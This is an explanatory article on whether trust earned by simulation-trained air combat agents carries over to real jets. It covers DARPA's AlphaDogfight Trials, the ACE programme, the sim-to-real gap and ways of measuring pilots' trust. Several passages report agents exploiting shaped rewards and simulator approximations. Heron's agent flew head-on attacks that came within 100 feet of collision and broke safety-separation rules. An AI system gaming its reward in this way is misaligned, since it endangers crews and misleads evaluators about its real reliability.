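# Whether trust in simulation-trained air combat agents carries over to real flight

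## Trust, evidence and the step from simulator to aircraft

An air combat agent is a computer program that chooses a fighter aircraft's manoeuvres. Since 2019 the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, have trained such agents to fight in simulators and then let them fly real jets. Most are neural networks that set the stick, rudder and throttle directly. Pilots have no written rules for predicting what the network will do next.

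In August 2020, a simulation-trained agent beat a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 in a simulator (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). Suppose someone proposes to load that agent into an F-16. An evaluator on the ground has to decide whether the flight should happen, and the test pilot in the cockpit has to decide whether to let the agent point the jet at another aircraft without intervening. Both need to know what they can infer from the five wins.

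The wins show only that the network could find winning manoeuvres against that pilot, in that simulator, with the information the simulator supplied. Expecting the same result in a real jet also requires assuming that the jet responds to the controls as the simulated one did, that information about the opponent is as accurate and prompt, and that the opponent does things the agent's training prepared it for. The score also does not show how close the agent came to hitting the other aircraft.

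### How an agent learns to fight

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. As DeMay and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action, the simulated environment returns a new state and a reward (positive or negative), and over many repetitions the agent arrives at a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that collects a high total reward. Write π for the policy, s for the state, a for the action and r for the reward. Training looks for the π that maximises

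$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the simulator computes each next state. In flight, the air, the engine and the other pilot determine the next state. The same π then has a different score, J_real(π), and nothing in the training run measures it.

Dogfights suit this method because the rules are fixed and a simulator can run them much faster than real time. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator for the 2020 contest, trained its agent against a pool of the agent's earlier copies so that the newest version would not learn to beat only one style. The reward is harder to get right. A win or loss at the end of a fight is a sparse signal, so developers often add smaller rewards along the way. DeMay and colleagues warn that these tend to encourage behaviour that nobody intended. For example, a bonus for pointing the nose at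 the opponent also rewards flying a collision course.

Every simulator contains approximations, and a search over a very large number of fights will also find manoeuvres that score well only because an approximation is wrong. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of robots trained in simulation, lists exploiting inaccurate dynamics as a cause of poorer real-world performance. If a simulated F-16 keeps slightly more speed in a hard turn than a real one would, an agent will learn to turn too hard for the real aircraft, and during training this will look like skill. Unlike a human pilot, who brings habits from real aircraft to the simulator, the agent has no other experience to draw on.

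### The simulation gap

The simulation gap is the difference between simulated and real dynamics, sensors, delays and opponents. Transfer is the degree to which an agent behaves in real flight as it learned to in simulation. A small gap in something the agent depends on may harm transfer more than a large gap in something it never uses.

The F-16's designers made it aerodynamically unstable so that it would be more agile, and a flight control computer keeps it flyable. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, repeats the saying that an F-16 pilot does not fly the aircraft but sends it a "request". An agent does the same, so its behaviour depends on how the control layers beneath it respond. A simulation experiment in *BVR Sim* (2026) illustrates how much this can matter. Researchers trained an agent only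 on a simulated F-16 and then moved it, unchanged, to other simulated aircraft. In an F-22 it won 80% of its fights when they adapted the low-level controller to that aircraft, and none of 960 when they left the F-16 settings in place. In an F/A-18 the figures were 22% and 2%. The network was the same in both conditions, and only the response to its commands differed. Changing the type of aircraft is a much cruder disturbance than going from a good F-16 model to a real F-16, so the size of these drops is little guide to how an agent would perform in the X-62A or any other real jet.

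Delay is easier to quantify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers humanoid robots, adds up five delays: the time taken to sense the world, estimate the machine's own state from the readings, run the network, pass messages between components and move the actuators. Each may be small, but if they total a fifth of a second, two jets flying at each other at 250 metres a second apiece will be 100 metres closer when the aircraft begins to respond than when its sensors took the measurement.

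Sensor error may be the largest part of the gap between simulator and aircraft, but the early flights largely left it out. In DARPA's flight tests, Search explains, the agent received the opponent's state as data, perhaps fewer than 100 parameters, instead of working it out from sensors. In practice, radar warning receivers report threats that are not there, radars can return ambiguous ranges and speeds, infrared trackers lose a target against a low-contrast sky, and without GPS an inertial navigation system can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, describes how a policy trained on perfect information can fail when it gets noisy estimates. The policy enters states that its training covered poorly, acts badly there, and so ends up in even less familiar states.

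A human pilot can also create situations that an agent never met in training, even if it has met a great many by fighting copies of itself and a set of scripted programs. Developers can widen training by varying the simulator's properties from fight to fight (domain randomisation), but only in ways they have thought of.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an agent when failure would have serious consequences. The standard account comes from research on automation in general. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about the automation shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person may or may not act on that intention.

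Reliance is what a pilot does with the agent, whether that is leaving it in control, watching it closely or taking over. It often doesn't match the pilot's trust, because workload and self-confidence also affect what people do. A test pilot may leave a distrusted agent in control because the test calls for it, or disconnect a trusted one because a safety rule requires it. A log of who held the controls is therefore a poor measure of trust, and questionnaires about trust don't reliably predict whether a pilot will leave the agent in control.

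Trust in an agent should match how reliable the agent is in the situation at hand, and it is called calibrated when it does. Overtrust exceeds that reliability, and undertrust falls short of it. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a case of overtrust: its crew let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Paper-mill operators showed undertrust when they rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. Lee and See also describe specificity, which is how far a person's trust depends on the particular function and moment rather than on the system as a whole.

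In an invented example, an agent flies close passes against another jet. It keeps a safe distance in 98 passes out of 100 when it gets the other jet's exact position over a data link, but in only 70 when it has to use its own radar. A pilot who knows neither figure guesses 80 for both. After watching twenty passes with the data link, all of them safe, the pilot raises both guesses to 95.

| Source of the other jet's position | Safe passes per 100 | Pilot's guess before | Pilot's guess after |
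| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data link | 98 | 80 | 95 |
| Own radar | 70 | 80 | 95 |

The pilot's error shrinks from 18 points to 3 with the data link but grows from 10 to 25 with the radar. A questionnaire would show a rise in trust, yet the pilot would be worse prepared for the first radar flight than before the twenty passes. The mistake is understandable, because the passes went well and gave the pilot no way to separate the agent's ability from the conditions it flew in. The passes were also weak evidence even for the conditions in which they were flown, since an agent that failed one pass in ten would still complete twenty in a row about 12% of the time.

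Lee and See name three bases for trust in automation: performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). The process of a neural network gives a pilot very little basis for trust, so the pilot's trust depends heavily on past performance. Lee and See report that trust with a single basis can be volatile.

### Assurance and the build-up approach

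Assurance is the evidence evaluators use to approve a test or a use, regardless of how any pilot feels. Edwards Air Force Base in California, where the main flights took place, has a formal process for this. According to the *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025), independent reviewers check that the test team has found the hazards specific to the test and done enough to address them. The reviewers then judge the remaining risk and advise the officer who makes the decision. In an older account, the Flight Test Safety Committee, a body that serves test crews, says that the higher the remaining risk, the more senior the person who must accept it.

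Simulation serves this process mainly as a source of predictions. In *Test Plan Author's Guide*, Carlson, Liebmann and colleagues (2022) tell Edwards test teams to state the results they expect and the source of each expectation, down to the model's version number. Teams can then recognise when a system is misbehaving and judge whether to continue. For an agent trained in simulation, a forecast of each manoeuvre that evaluators can check against the flight is about the most useful thing the simulator can provide them. The guide allows simulation to replace some flying, for instance when a test would need a very large number of points, but asks teams to consider whether anyone has validated the model.

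In the air, testers use a build-up approach, starting with lower-risk conditions and moving to higher-risk ones only after each step gives the expected result. Choosing the order takes thought. Allan Jespersen, a test pilot school instructor, points out in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact* (2021) that a small sideways stick input rolls the T-6B trainer so slowly that the nose drops while the aircraft is upside down, and the roll ends in a steep dive. Starting with a larger input is safer. A learned agent makes the ordering harder, because a test point that is gentle on the airframe may lie well outside the conditions the network was trained on.

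The last safeguard is the safety pilot, who sits in the aircraft and can disconnect the agent and fly. Most of this work uses the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 of the Air Force Test Pilot School, modified so that experimental software can control it. Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* states that a safety pilot is always aboard when the test system is in use. The Air Current reports that the jet also has automatic "safety trips", which date from the 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. An evaluator can approve a flight by relying on the pilot and the trips to catch a bad agent, so approval of such a flight is weak evidence that anyone had found the agent itself reliable.

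### What ACE set out to do

DARPA began the Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019 to increase pilots' trust in combat autonomy. In its programme summary, *ACE*, DARPA promises methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" that trust. It planned for software to handle the manoeuvring while the pilot directs the wider battle. DARPA chose dogfights for the programme even though it expected them to be rare in future wars. According to DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), new fighter pilots learn dogfighting because it builds performance and trust, and it has a clear objective, a measurable outcome and known physical limits. The programme manager, Dan Javorsek, said that the scenarios would get harder only once human pilots were confident in the agents. Progress to the next test therefore depends on pilots' trust, whereas under the Edwards procedures it depends on assurance.

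### Five expansions of autonomy

The Air Force and DARPA have since given the agents more freedom, or set out to, in five steps. Each step involves a part of the gap between simulation and real flight that earlier evidence did not cover.

1. From the simulator to a real jet with simulated opponents. In December 2022 agents flew the X-62A on 12 flights, and an official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force Research Laboratory, called flying them critical "to validate the difference from the simulator to live flights". The original plan had a stage with small-scale aircraft in between. DARPA skipped it, which saved a year or more according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), and also removed a rung from the build-up.
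2. To a crewed opponent at close range. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) dates the first such fights, against an F-16 with a human pilot, to 2023. The opponent could now improvise, and a mistake put a second aircraft's crew at risk.
3. To live sensor data. The X-62A is due to get a radar, and in February 2026 The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) still described test pilots aboard to disengage the agent. By August, as Bennet (2026) reports, the Test Pilot School had completed a campaign on AI-driven control from sensor to vehicle.
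4. To modified standard F-16s, under a programme called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-Generation Operations Model). The three decades of demonstrated safety protections that the Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* cites belong to the X-62A alone.
5. To aircraft with nobody aboard, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, of which the Air Force plans more than a thousand according to Search. No safety pilot can take the controls in the cockpit, so evidence about the agent and its automatic protections has to carry weight that a person carried in the earlier tests.

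## The AlphaDogfight Trials, 2019–2020

The simulated 5–0 win came at the end of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a year-long contest that DARPA started before it asked companies to bid for ACE's dogfighting software. DARPA (2019) described the Trials as related to ACE but not formally part of it, and hoped they would widen the pool of bidders. DeMay and colleagues, who ran the contest at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, list three questions behind it, none of which required a real aircraft to answer: whether a program could learn close-range air combat, whether companies from outside the traditional defence industry would take part, and whether a contest would speed up development.

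Eight teams competed without prize money: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They ranged from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

### Events, simulator and scoring

The first event, in November 2019, was an exhibition in which the teams' agents fought opponents written by the laboratory. Ranking began in January 2020, against harder opponents, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials Competition, Final Round*. The simulated aircraft also changed from an F-15 to an F-16 between the two events, as Trevithick noted in *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020). DARPA had planned to hold the final near Las Vegas,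 with Air Force fighter pilots watching and criticising, but because of the pandemic it was held online on 18–20 August. There were also two extra practice rounds, in May and July, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020). In the May round, the teams' agents fought each other.

The laboratory built the contest on JSBSim, an open-source program that computes how an aircraft moves. JSBSim's F-16 model takes the same kinds of input as the real jet's flight control system, so an agent had to control the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle, up to 50 times per simulated second. This was harder than the task in most earlier research, where learning agents either chose from a set of ready-made manoeuvres or flew in much cruder simulators (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*).

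The gun was a simplification. No bullets flew. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, extending one degree to each side. With d as the distance in feet, the damage per second was

$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500} \quad \text{for } 500 \le d \le 3000, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A fight ended when one aircraft had no health left, or in a draw after 300 seconds. An aircraft that went below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that represented the ground, lost immediately.

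This formula makes close head-on attacks very effective. Two jets flying straight at each other at 500 miles an hour each would cross the whole gun zone in 1.7 seconds, with half of the damage coming in the last half-second, as the distance between them fell from about 1,230 feet to 500. They would collide a third of a second later. In training, US fighter pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other, so the simulated gun was most destructive at a range that pilots habitually avoid.

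The laboratory's own agents served as opponents of increasing difficulty. The easiest, Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed, much like a cruise missile. Next was Rosie, which made small timed changes of height and speed. BUD FSM, a scripted agent meant to resemble a novice pilot, was harder. It recognised the state of the fight and picked a prepared response. For instance, a scripted agent with an enemy closing from behind could slow down suddenly so that the enemy overshot. The most difficult opponent, AlphaMav0, had learned by fighting itself instead of being scripted.

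### Self-play, ratings and shaped rewards

The laboratory trained its learned agents in a framework called the Coliseum. As DeMay and colleagues describe it, the procedure is a loop:

1. The developers store a copy of the untrained agent.
2. The agent fights stored copies and adjusts its policy towards whatever earned more reward. The framework picks opponents at random, with better odds for the more skilled ones.
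3. At intervals the framework works out what share of these fights the agent is winning.
4. Once that share reaches a target, the framework freezes a new copy, adds it to the store and goes back to step 2.

The agent therefore always has an opponent of about its own strength. This helps it learn, because it would lose every fight against a far stronger opponent without finding out which mistake mattered most, and it would learn nothing from fighting a far weaker one.

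To choose opponents by skill, the framework has to measure skill, and for this it uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each agent has a number R, and the gap between two numbers predicts the result. In the common chess form, agent A's expected score against agent B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

so a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%. After each game the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was a surprise. An Elo rating is only ever relative to the pool of opponents. If an agent and all its stored copies have the same blind spot, none of them will exploit it, and the ratings will keep climbing.

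Self-play does not solve the problem of sparse rewards. An untrained agent may fly thousands of fights without once pointing its nose at the opponent, and so have nothing to learn from. One remedy is a curriculum, in which the agent starts with an easier version of the task and the framework moves it a step closer to the real one each time its win rate is high enough. The other is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for intermediate progress. DeMay and colleagues preferred the curriculum. They argue that shaping risks unintended behaviour and limits what the agent can discover by specifying part of the solution in advance.

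### Lockheed Martin's agent

Lockheed Martin's team relied heavily on reward shaping, and Pope and colleagues published the details. The team's agent, PHANG-MAN, has four neural networks. Three can each fly a whole fight, and the fourth, the policy selector, selects ten times a second which of the three controls the aircraft.

The inputs included the aircraft's own speed, attitude, accelerations, control-surface positions and fuel. For the opponent they included height, attitude, velocity, turn rates and even angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. The simulator supplied all of this without noise. The training method, soft actor-critic, adds a term to the usual total of rewards:

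$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \,\big].$$

Here H is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads probability over many actions, and α sets the weight given to entropy. This term keeps the agent trying alternatives until one clearly yields more reward.

The three flying networks differ mainly in their rewards. The first, called Control Zone, learned the textbook approach of getting behind the opponent and staying there. Its main position reward is

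$$r = (\bar\theta - 2)\, S(\bar\phi) - \bar\theta + 1.$$

The first angle, θ̄, is 0 when the agent's nose points at the opponent and 1 when it points directly away. The second, φ̄, is 0 when the agent is directly behind the opponent's tail and 1 when it is directly in front of the opponent's nose. S is a smooth step that rises from 0 to 1 as φ̄ passes one half. An agent behind its opponent and pointing at it gets +1, and an agent with an opponent behind it gets −1. In a head-on pass, θ̄ is 0 and φ̄ is 1, so the agent gets −1, the same score as when it is being chased.

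For the other two networks, the Aggressive Shooter and the Conservative Shooter, the developers replaced that term with −θ̄ to the power 4/9, which ignores where the opponent is pointing. The same head-on pass gets 0, the best possible value, and both networks learned to attack from any direction, including head-on. The Aggressive Shooter earned more for hits at close range, while the Conservative Shooter earned the same at any distance within the gun zone. All three networks also lost reward for flying too low and letting the opponent aim at them. Neither shooter had a penalty for near collisions.

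Each flying network took up to a month to train. The developers then froze all three and trained the selector for up to a week, with a reward close to the contest's scoring. They started with easy scripted opponents and later added earlier versions of the agent and imitations of rival teams' agents. Besides self-play, the agent faced thirty opponents in all, and it fought more often against those that were harder for it to beat.

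Before the final, the team tested each version in 100 fights against each of three opponents, running every starting position from both sides. The rest of the fights were draws.

| Opponent | First version, won–lost | Submitted version, won–lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First version | 58–18 | 64–15 |
| Conservative Shooter alone | 49–42 | 62–26 |
| Aggressive Shooter alone | 50–45 | 65–16 |

The submitted agent beat two of its own components flying alone, so switching between them helped. The first version beat itself 58–18, although an agent that fights its equal from both sides should come out about even. Something in the set-up must have favoured one side, so the differences between versions are more informative than the scores themselves. Every opponent also came from the same family as the agent. Pope and colleagues found no network that was best throughout, because the results depended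 on the opponent and the starting position, which can't be seen from a single skill rating.

Lockheed's team also found that identical networks given identical inputs produced slightly different outputs on a different type of graphics processor. The outputs differed at around the sixth decimal place, but at 50 commands a second the differences added up, turning some wins into losses and some losses into wins. The team suspected rounding, and trained the agent on truncated numbers so that it would behave the same on both machines. A real F-16 will differ from a simulated one by much more than this. That would not necessarily make the agent lose more often, since the changes went in both directions. But if such tiny differences can change who wins, a simulator is unlikely to forecast how a particular fight will unfold, and evaluators at Edwards want a forecast they can check against the flight.

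### Heron's agent and its "4 billion"

Heron's agent, Falco, was a single learned system. Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president of research, told Host in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* that it used reinforcement learning for everything from handling the aircraft to tactics, while other teams used hand-written expert systems or hybrids. Lead developer Benjamin Bell, quoted by Tech Monitor, said Heron trained Falco against a league of 102 other agents with different rewards and network designs. Bell said at the final that Falco sent commands about ten times a second, while most rivals seemed to send fifty. He thought the slower rate made the flying smoother and forced the agent to commit to a path that would hold the opponent in the cone (Aviation Today, 2020).

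Accounts of the training all give the figure of 4 billion but differ on what it counts. DIGIT reports over 4 billion simulations. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, which draws on interviews with Bell, reports "at least 4 billion training examples" for Heron, but also mentions billions of dogfights. It adds that the training took about five weeks and amounted to 30 years of flying.

The 4 billion training examples were almost certainly single decisions by Falco, spread over far fewer fights. Thirty years divided by 4 billion is about a quarter of a second, much too short for a dogfight, and completing 4 billion fights in five weeks would have meant finishing about 1,300 every second. If Falco made ten decisions a second, 4 billion decisions come to almost 13 years of simulated flight, which is the right order of magnitude for a figure given as "at least".

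### The final

On the first day of the final, the eight agents flew against five opponents from the laboratory, and on the second they fought each other. The top four advanced to a knockout round on 20 August, with 20 fights in each match. Lockheed beat PhysicsAI 13–2, Heron beat Aurora 17–2, and Heron then beat Lockheed 16–4. Over the three days, Heron's agent scored 213 kills against other programs and lost its own aircraft 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

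Heron's agent won by flying straight at its opponents and shooting. Lockheed's agent had its opponent in the gun cone 7% more than Heron's did, but from farther away, where the gun did less damage. Inside about 800 feet, Lockheed's agent tended to break off and set up for the next pass, while Heron's kept closing. In a straight head-on run, breaking off at 800 feet gives up about 23% of the available damage under the contest's formula.

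Pope and colleagues trace this habit to a decision they made during training. Fights between the shooters often ended so quickly that the networks saw few examples of shooting, so the developers gave both aircraft ten times the normal health. A single pass then rarely decided a fight, and a good position for the next pass was worth more. The agent also had no information about its opponent's remaining health, and sometimes let a nearly beaten opponent escape. Both choices had seemed likely to help the agent learn. It had learned the training simulator well, but aircraft in the contest had only normal health.

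The human pilot, identified only by the call sign Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. He sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. Each of the five fights began with neither side at an advantage, and the match took about ten minutes. Falco won most of the fights within the first few passes. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a serving squadron commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by Falco and none by Banger.

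Unlike Falco, Banger could learn during the match, and he lasted longer in each round, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. In the fifth round he took the fight down to the hard deck. The tactic was sensible because Heron's agents had previously flown into the deck in almost half of their defensive fights, as Bell told Aviation Week. But Heron had spent the months before the final fixing that problem, and Falco stayed above the deck.

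DARPA's publicity focused on Heron, but Lockheed's agent, which had just lost 16–4 to Heron's Falco, also fought a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course and won by the same 5–0 score. The second sweep makes it unlikely that Heron had merely found a trick that one pilot couldn't counter. It also suggests that something about the set-up favored programs in general, and that a match against a human in this simulator was too easy to distinguish a good agent from a better one.

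### From the simulator to a real F-16

The agents' largest advantage was probably that they knew the opponent's exact state. To do damage, Falco had to hold its nose within one degree of the other aircraft. One degree is about 52 feet at a range of 3,000 feet, and less than nine feet at 500. An error of that size in the opponent's estimated position would spoil the aim. Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who commentated on the final for DARPA, called the aiming "superhuman" but pointed out, as Aviation Today reports, that pilots never have perfect information about both aircraft in actual combat. Such agents did not receive live sensor data until the tests of 2025 and 2026. The simulated cockpit also gave the human pilot some information about the opponent's position, including an icon that pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view, but he still had to aim by hand from what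 he saw.

The gun in the Trials was easier to use than a real one because the agent only had to point at the target. A pilot firing bullets has to aim ahead of a moving target, allow for range and decide when to pull the trigger. Bell told Aviation Week that the cone avoided having to teach the agent when to fire, because training data on that is "really sparse". The Trials also had no missiles, though in a real engagement missiles might end the fight before anyone got within 3,000 feet. Each fight had one opponent, so the agent never had to choose between targets or account for a second aircraft behind it.

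Heron's head-on attacks would have broken the training rules for real pilots. According to Aviation Week, two of these rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to shoot from more than 135 degrees off the opponent's tail, which excludes shots from ahead. Javorsek, the ACE programme manager, said that both aircraft in the final "were violating routinely". The Center for Public Integrity reports that Heron's agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Distance also matters in combat, because a jet that destroys its target at very close range may fly through the debris.

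Banger argued that the rules had shaped his habits, and that the agent exploited them. Such rules would not apply in a war, and he said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that kind of shot at an enemy. The tactic may therefore still be useful in combat. The missing rules matter more for the next flight test, where the other aircraft has a crew and the rules do apply. An agent that has to follow them cannot use the tactic that won most of the fights, so the 5–0 score is weak evidence of how well it would perform. Real jets with agents aboard began dogfighting in September 2023, according to Fortune (2024).

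Flying in a virtual reality headset had both disadvantages and advantages for Banger. GTRI (2020), the Georgia Tech team, whose agent finished sixth, noted that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality and that the outcome might have been different in a more familiar setting. But Banger also avoided the physical strain of real flight. In the last fight both aircraft turned for a long time at 9 g, or nine times the force of gravity. The squadron commander recalls holding 9 g in a centrifuge for about 30 seconds and then going home for a nap. In a real cockpit Banger would have had better cues but been much more tired, and this match can't show which would have mattered more.

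Five fights are also a small sample. An agent with a 70% chance of winning each fight would win five in a row about one time in six. The count of 15 gun attacks to none is better evidence than the score, and it leaves little doubt that Falco was much stronger than Banger in this simulator. It is weaker evidence about other pilots, because all five fights were against the same person, who had never faced such an opponent and was visibly improving. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* reports that DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that other pilots could try.

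The agents trained and competed in the same simulator, JSBSim, so the contest could not expose a manoeuvre that worked only because of a modelling error. Researchers generally regard JSBSim as accurate, but its F-16 model was a public, unclassified version. Before moving to real aircraft, Pope and colleagues wanted to add imperfect information, domain randomisation and other aircraft models, which their agent had not yet faced.

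### What the result justified

DARPA officials disagreed about how much the trials had shown. The Center for Public Integrity reports that David Honey, the agency's acting deputy director, opened the final by saying that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. Javorsek was far more cautious, telling Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won*, that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that "we pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone". He estimated that even a finished system would take about ten years to get into a combat jet.

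Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, was harsher. In FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*, she called the event "totally AI theater" and said she suspected that DARPA had chosen dogfighting because it was cool and fairly easy to program. She still thought this kind of developmental work was important, and wanted much harder tests to follow. The contest's defenders reply that it was never supposed to prove anything about real combat. DeMay and colleagues call it a risk-reduction effort for ACE, a cheap way to find out whether the larger programme had a chance. Mock claimed only that the agents worked "in this specific scenario".

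That reply is right about the organisers' aim, but it doesn't quite fit the way DARPA talked about trust. Before the final, Javorsek said the Trials were "all about increasing trust in AI", whichever side won. Afterwards he said he would count the event a success if it convinced even a couple of pilots that the agent was making intelligent decisions. Persuading pilots is a different aim from reducing technical risk, and a one-sided win on a live broadcast could raise their trust well beyond what the evidence supported. Banger was more exact. He said it would show a lack of integrity to deny that he trusted the agent's fine motor control and its ability to score kills. He had just seen it do both, and he didn't say whether he trusted it to keep a safe distance or cope with a faulty radar.

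The Trials reduced risk in the way DeMay and colleagues had hoped. Within about four months the leading agents were flying in ways that resembled standard fighter manoeuvres, and within a year two of them, built in quite different ways, had each beaten an expert pilot 5–0. The winner came from a small company that was not a traditional defence contractor. These results made it reasonable to fund the next stage, in which ACE was to try such agents on small unmanned aircraft and then on full-size jets, and to measure pilots' trust there. There would have been little reason to pay for those aircraft if the agents had failed even with perfect information and a forgiving gun.

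## Measuring pilots' trust in live flight, 2021–2026

DARPA began measuring pilots' trust during flights in a real jet almost two years before a learned agent first flew the X-62A. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* (March 2021) reported that test pilots had been flying in an L-29 trainer with sensors in its cockpit. ACE's agents were still fighting only in simulators.

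The L-29 is a two-seat jet built in Czechoslovakia from the 1950s. According to the University of Iowa (2026), the flights took place at the Operator Performance Laboratory, a flight-test group led by the engineering professor Thomas Schnell that can modify its L-29s to mimic an F-16. SoarTech, one of the eight AlphaDogfight teams, led the first phase of the trust research. It described the job as measuring the pilot's trust, assessing it against what the agent can do, and bringing the two into line. In November 2021, Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reported that the team had measured and modelled trust, and that comparing it with the agent's ability was "the next step".

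### How the flights worked

The experiments imitated the division of labour that DARPA planned for future fighters. In the L-29, a battle-management task on a display kept the evaluation pilot busy while the aircraft manoeuvred against an opponent, though the pilot could take over from the agent. Sensors tracked the pilot's head and eyes and recorded physiological signs of effort.

According to The War Zone, a safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls to carry out the agent's decisions, and for the pilot under evaluation it was "as if the AI is flying the jet".

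A good reason to fly a real jet, despite the expense, was that trust, as Lee and See define it, involves vulnerability, and a pilot in a simulator isn't vulnerable to much. In the L-29, the pilot felt real g forces and could hit the ground.

### What a glance can mean

*Automating Flight Control*, a trade article from April 2021, explains how researchers inferred trust from gaze. A pilot who doubts the agent will keep looking out of the window to check on the fight, while one who trusts it will get on with the battle-management task. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a set of briefing slides, describes much the same method. The pilot divides attention between a mission commander's task and a semi-automated dogfight, while eye tracking in the helmet records where the pilot looks.

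A simple way to put a number on this is the share of looking time that goes to the fight,

$$c = \frac{t_{\text{fight}}}{t_{\text{fight}} + t_{\text{task}}}.$$

A pilot who watches the fight for 15 seconds of a minute and the display for the other 45 has a c of 25%. If c falls to 10% on the next flight, it may seem that the pilot now trusts the agent more.

Suppose, though, that the pilot is dividing attention sensibly. Let p be the pilot's estimate of the chance that, in the next few seconds, the agent will make a dangerous mistake that only the pilot's watching would catch. Let L be the harm that catching it would prevent, and v the value of spending those seconds on the display. Watching the fight is worthwhile when

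$$pL > v.$$

Trust in the agent affects c only through p, which also depends on who else is watching. A competent safety pilot in the front seat will catch most mistakes while the evaluation pilot looks down, so p is small even if the evaluation pilot thinks the agent is poor. Researchers can also unintentionally raise v by making the display task harder or telling pilots that it counts. In both cases, c falls although the pilot's opinion of the agent hasn't changed.

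There are more mundane explanations too. A hard turn makes it difficult for pilots to move their heads, and reading a display while someone else maneuvers the aircraft sharply can make them feel sick, which people commonly relieve by looking at the horizon. Fighter pilots also learn early to keep their eyes on the opponent. And pilots may stop checking because they are overloaded. Beth Hartzler, a research scientist at the training company CAE USA, warned in a 2023 conference paper that a high workload may lead operators to rely on a system that doesn't deserve it.

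Strictly speaking, gaze measures reliance rather than trust. It has a clear advantage over a log of who held the controls because it varies from second to second, even in a fight where the pilot never takes over.

### Nine pilots and nine vignettes

The fullest published test of these ideas comes from the doctoral work of Patrick Highland. He is an Air Force test pilot with more than 3,300 flying hours, according to DARPA's *Lt Col Patrick Highland*. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) asked whether researchers could measure trust objectively and in real time during a close-range dogfight. Earlier work had mostly relied on people's own ratings, analysed afterwards, and had looked at simulated ground combat or civil aviation.

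Nine evaluation pilots took part, and the experiment consisted of nine vignettes, or short combat scenarios, in live flight. In each one the pilot carried out a mission manager's task while monitoring the agent. The researchers recorded eye movements, mental workload in real time and performance on the mission task. They concluded that three things could serve as potential indicators of trust:

- disengagement, meaning that the pilot takes control away from the agent;
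- the cross-check ratio, a measure of how much the pilot checks on the agent;
- mental workload, computed during the flight.

The team validated these indicators against traditional subjective measures of trust, which is reasonable evidence that the indicators and the pilots' own reports measure something in common. It can't show that the indicators are better than asking pilots, because the pilots' answers were the standard of comparison, and what people say about their trust doesn't reliably predict what they will do. The advantage of the indicators is that they can be measured during a fight. A pilot can't fill in a questionnaire in the middle of a 5 g turn, but a cockpit that is supposed to correct the pilot's trust during the fight needs a reading then.

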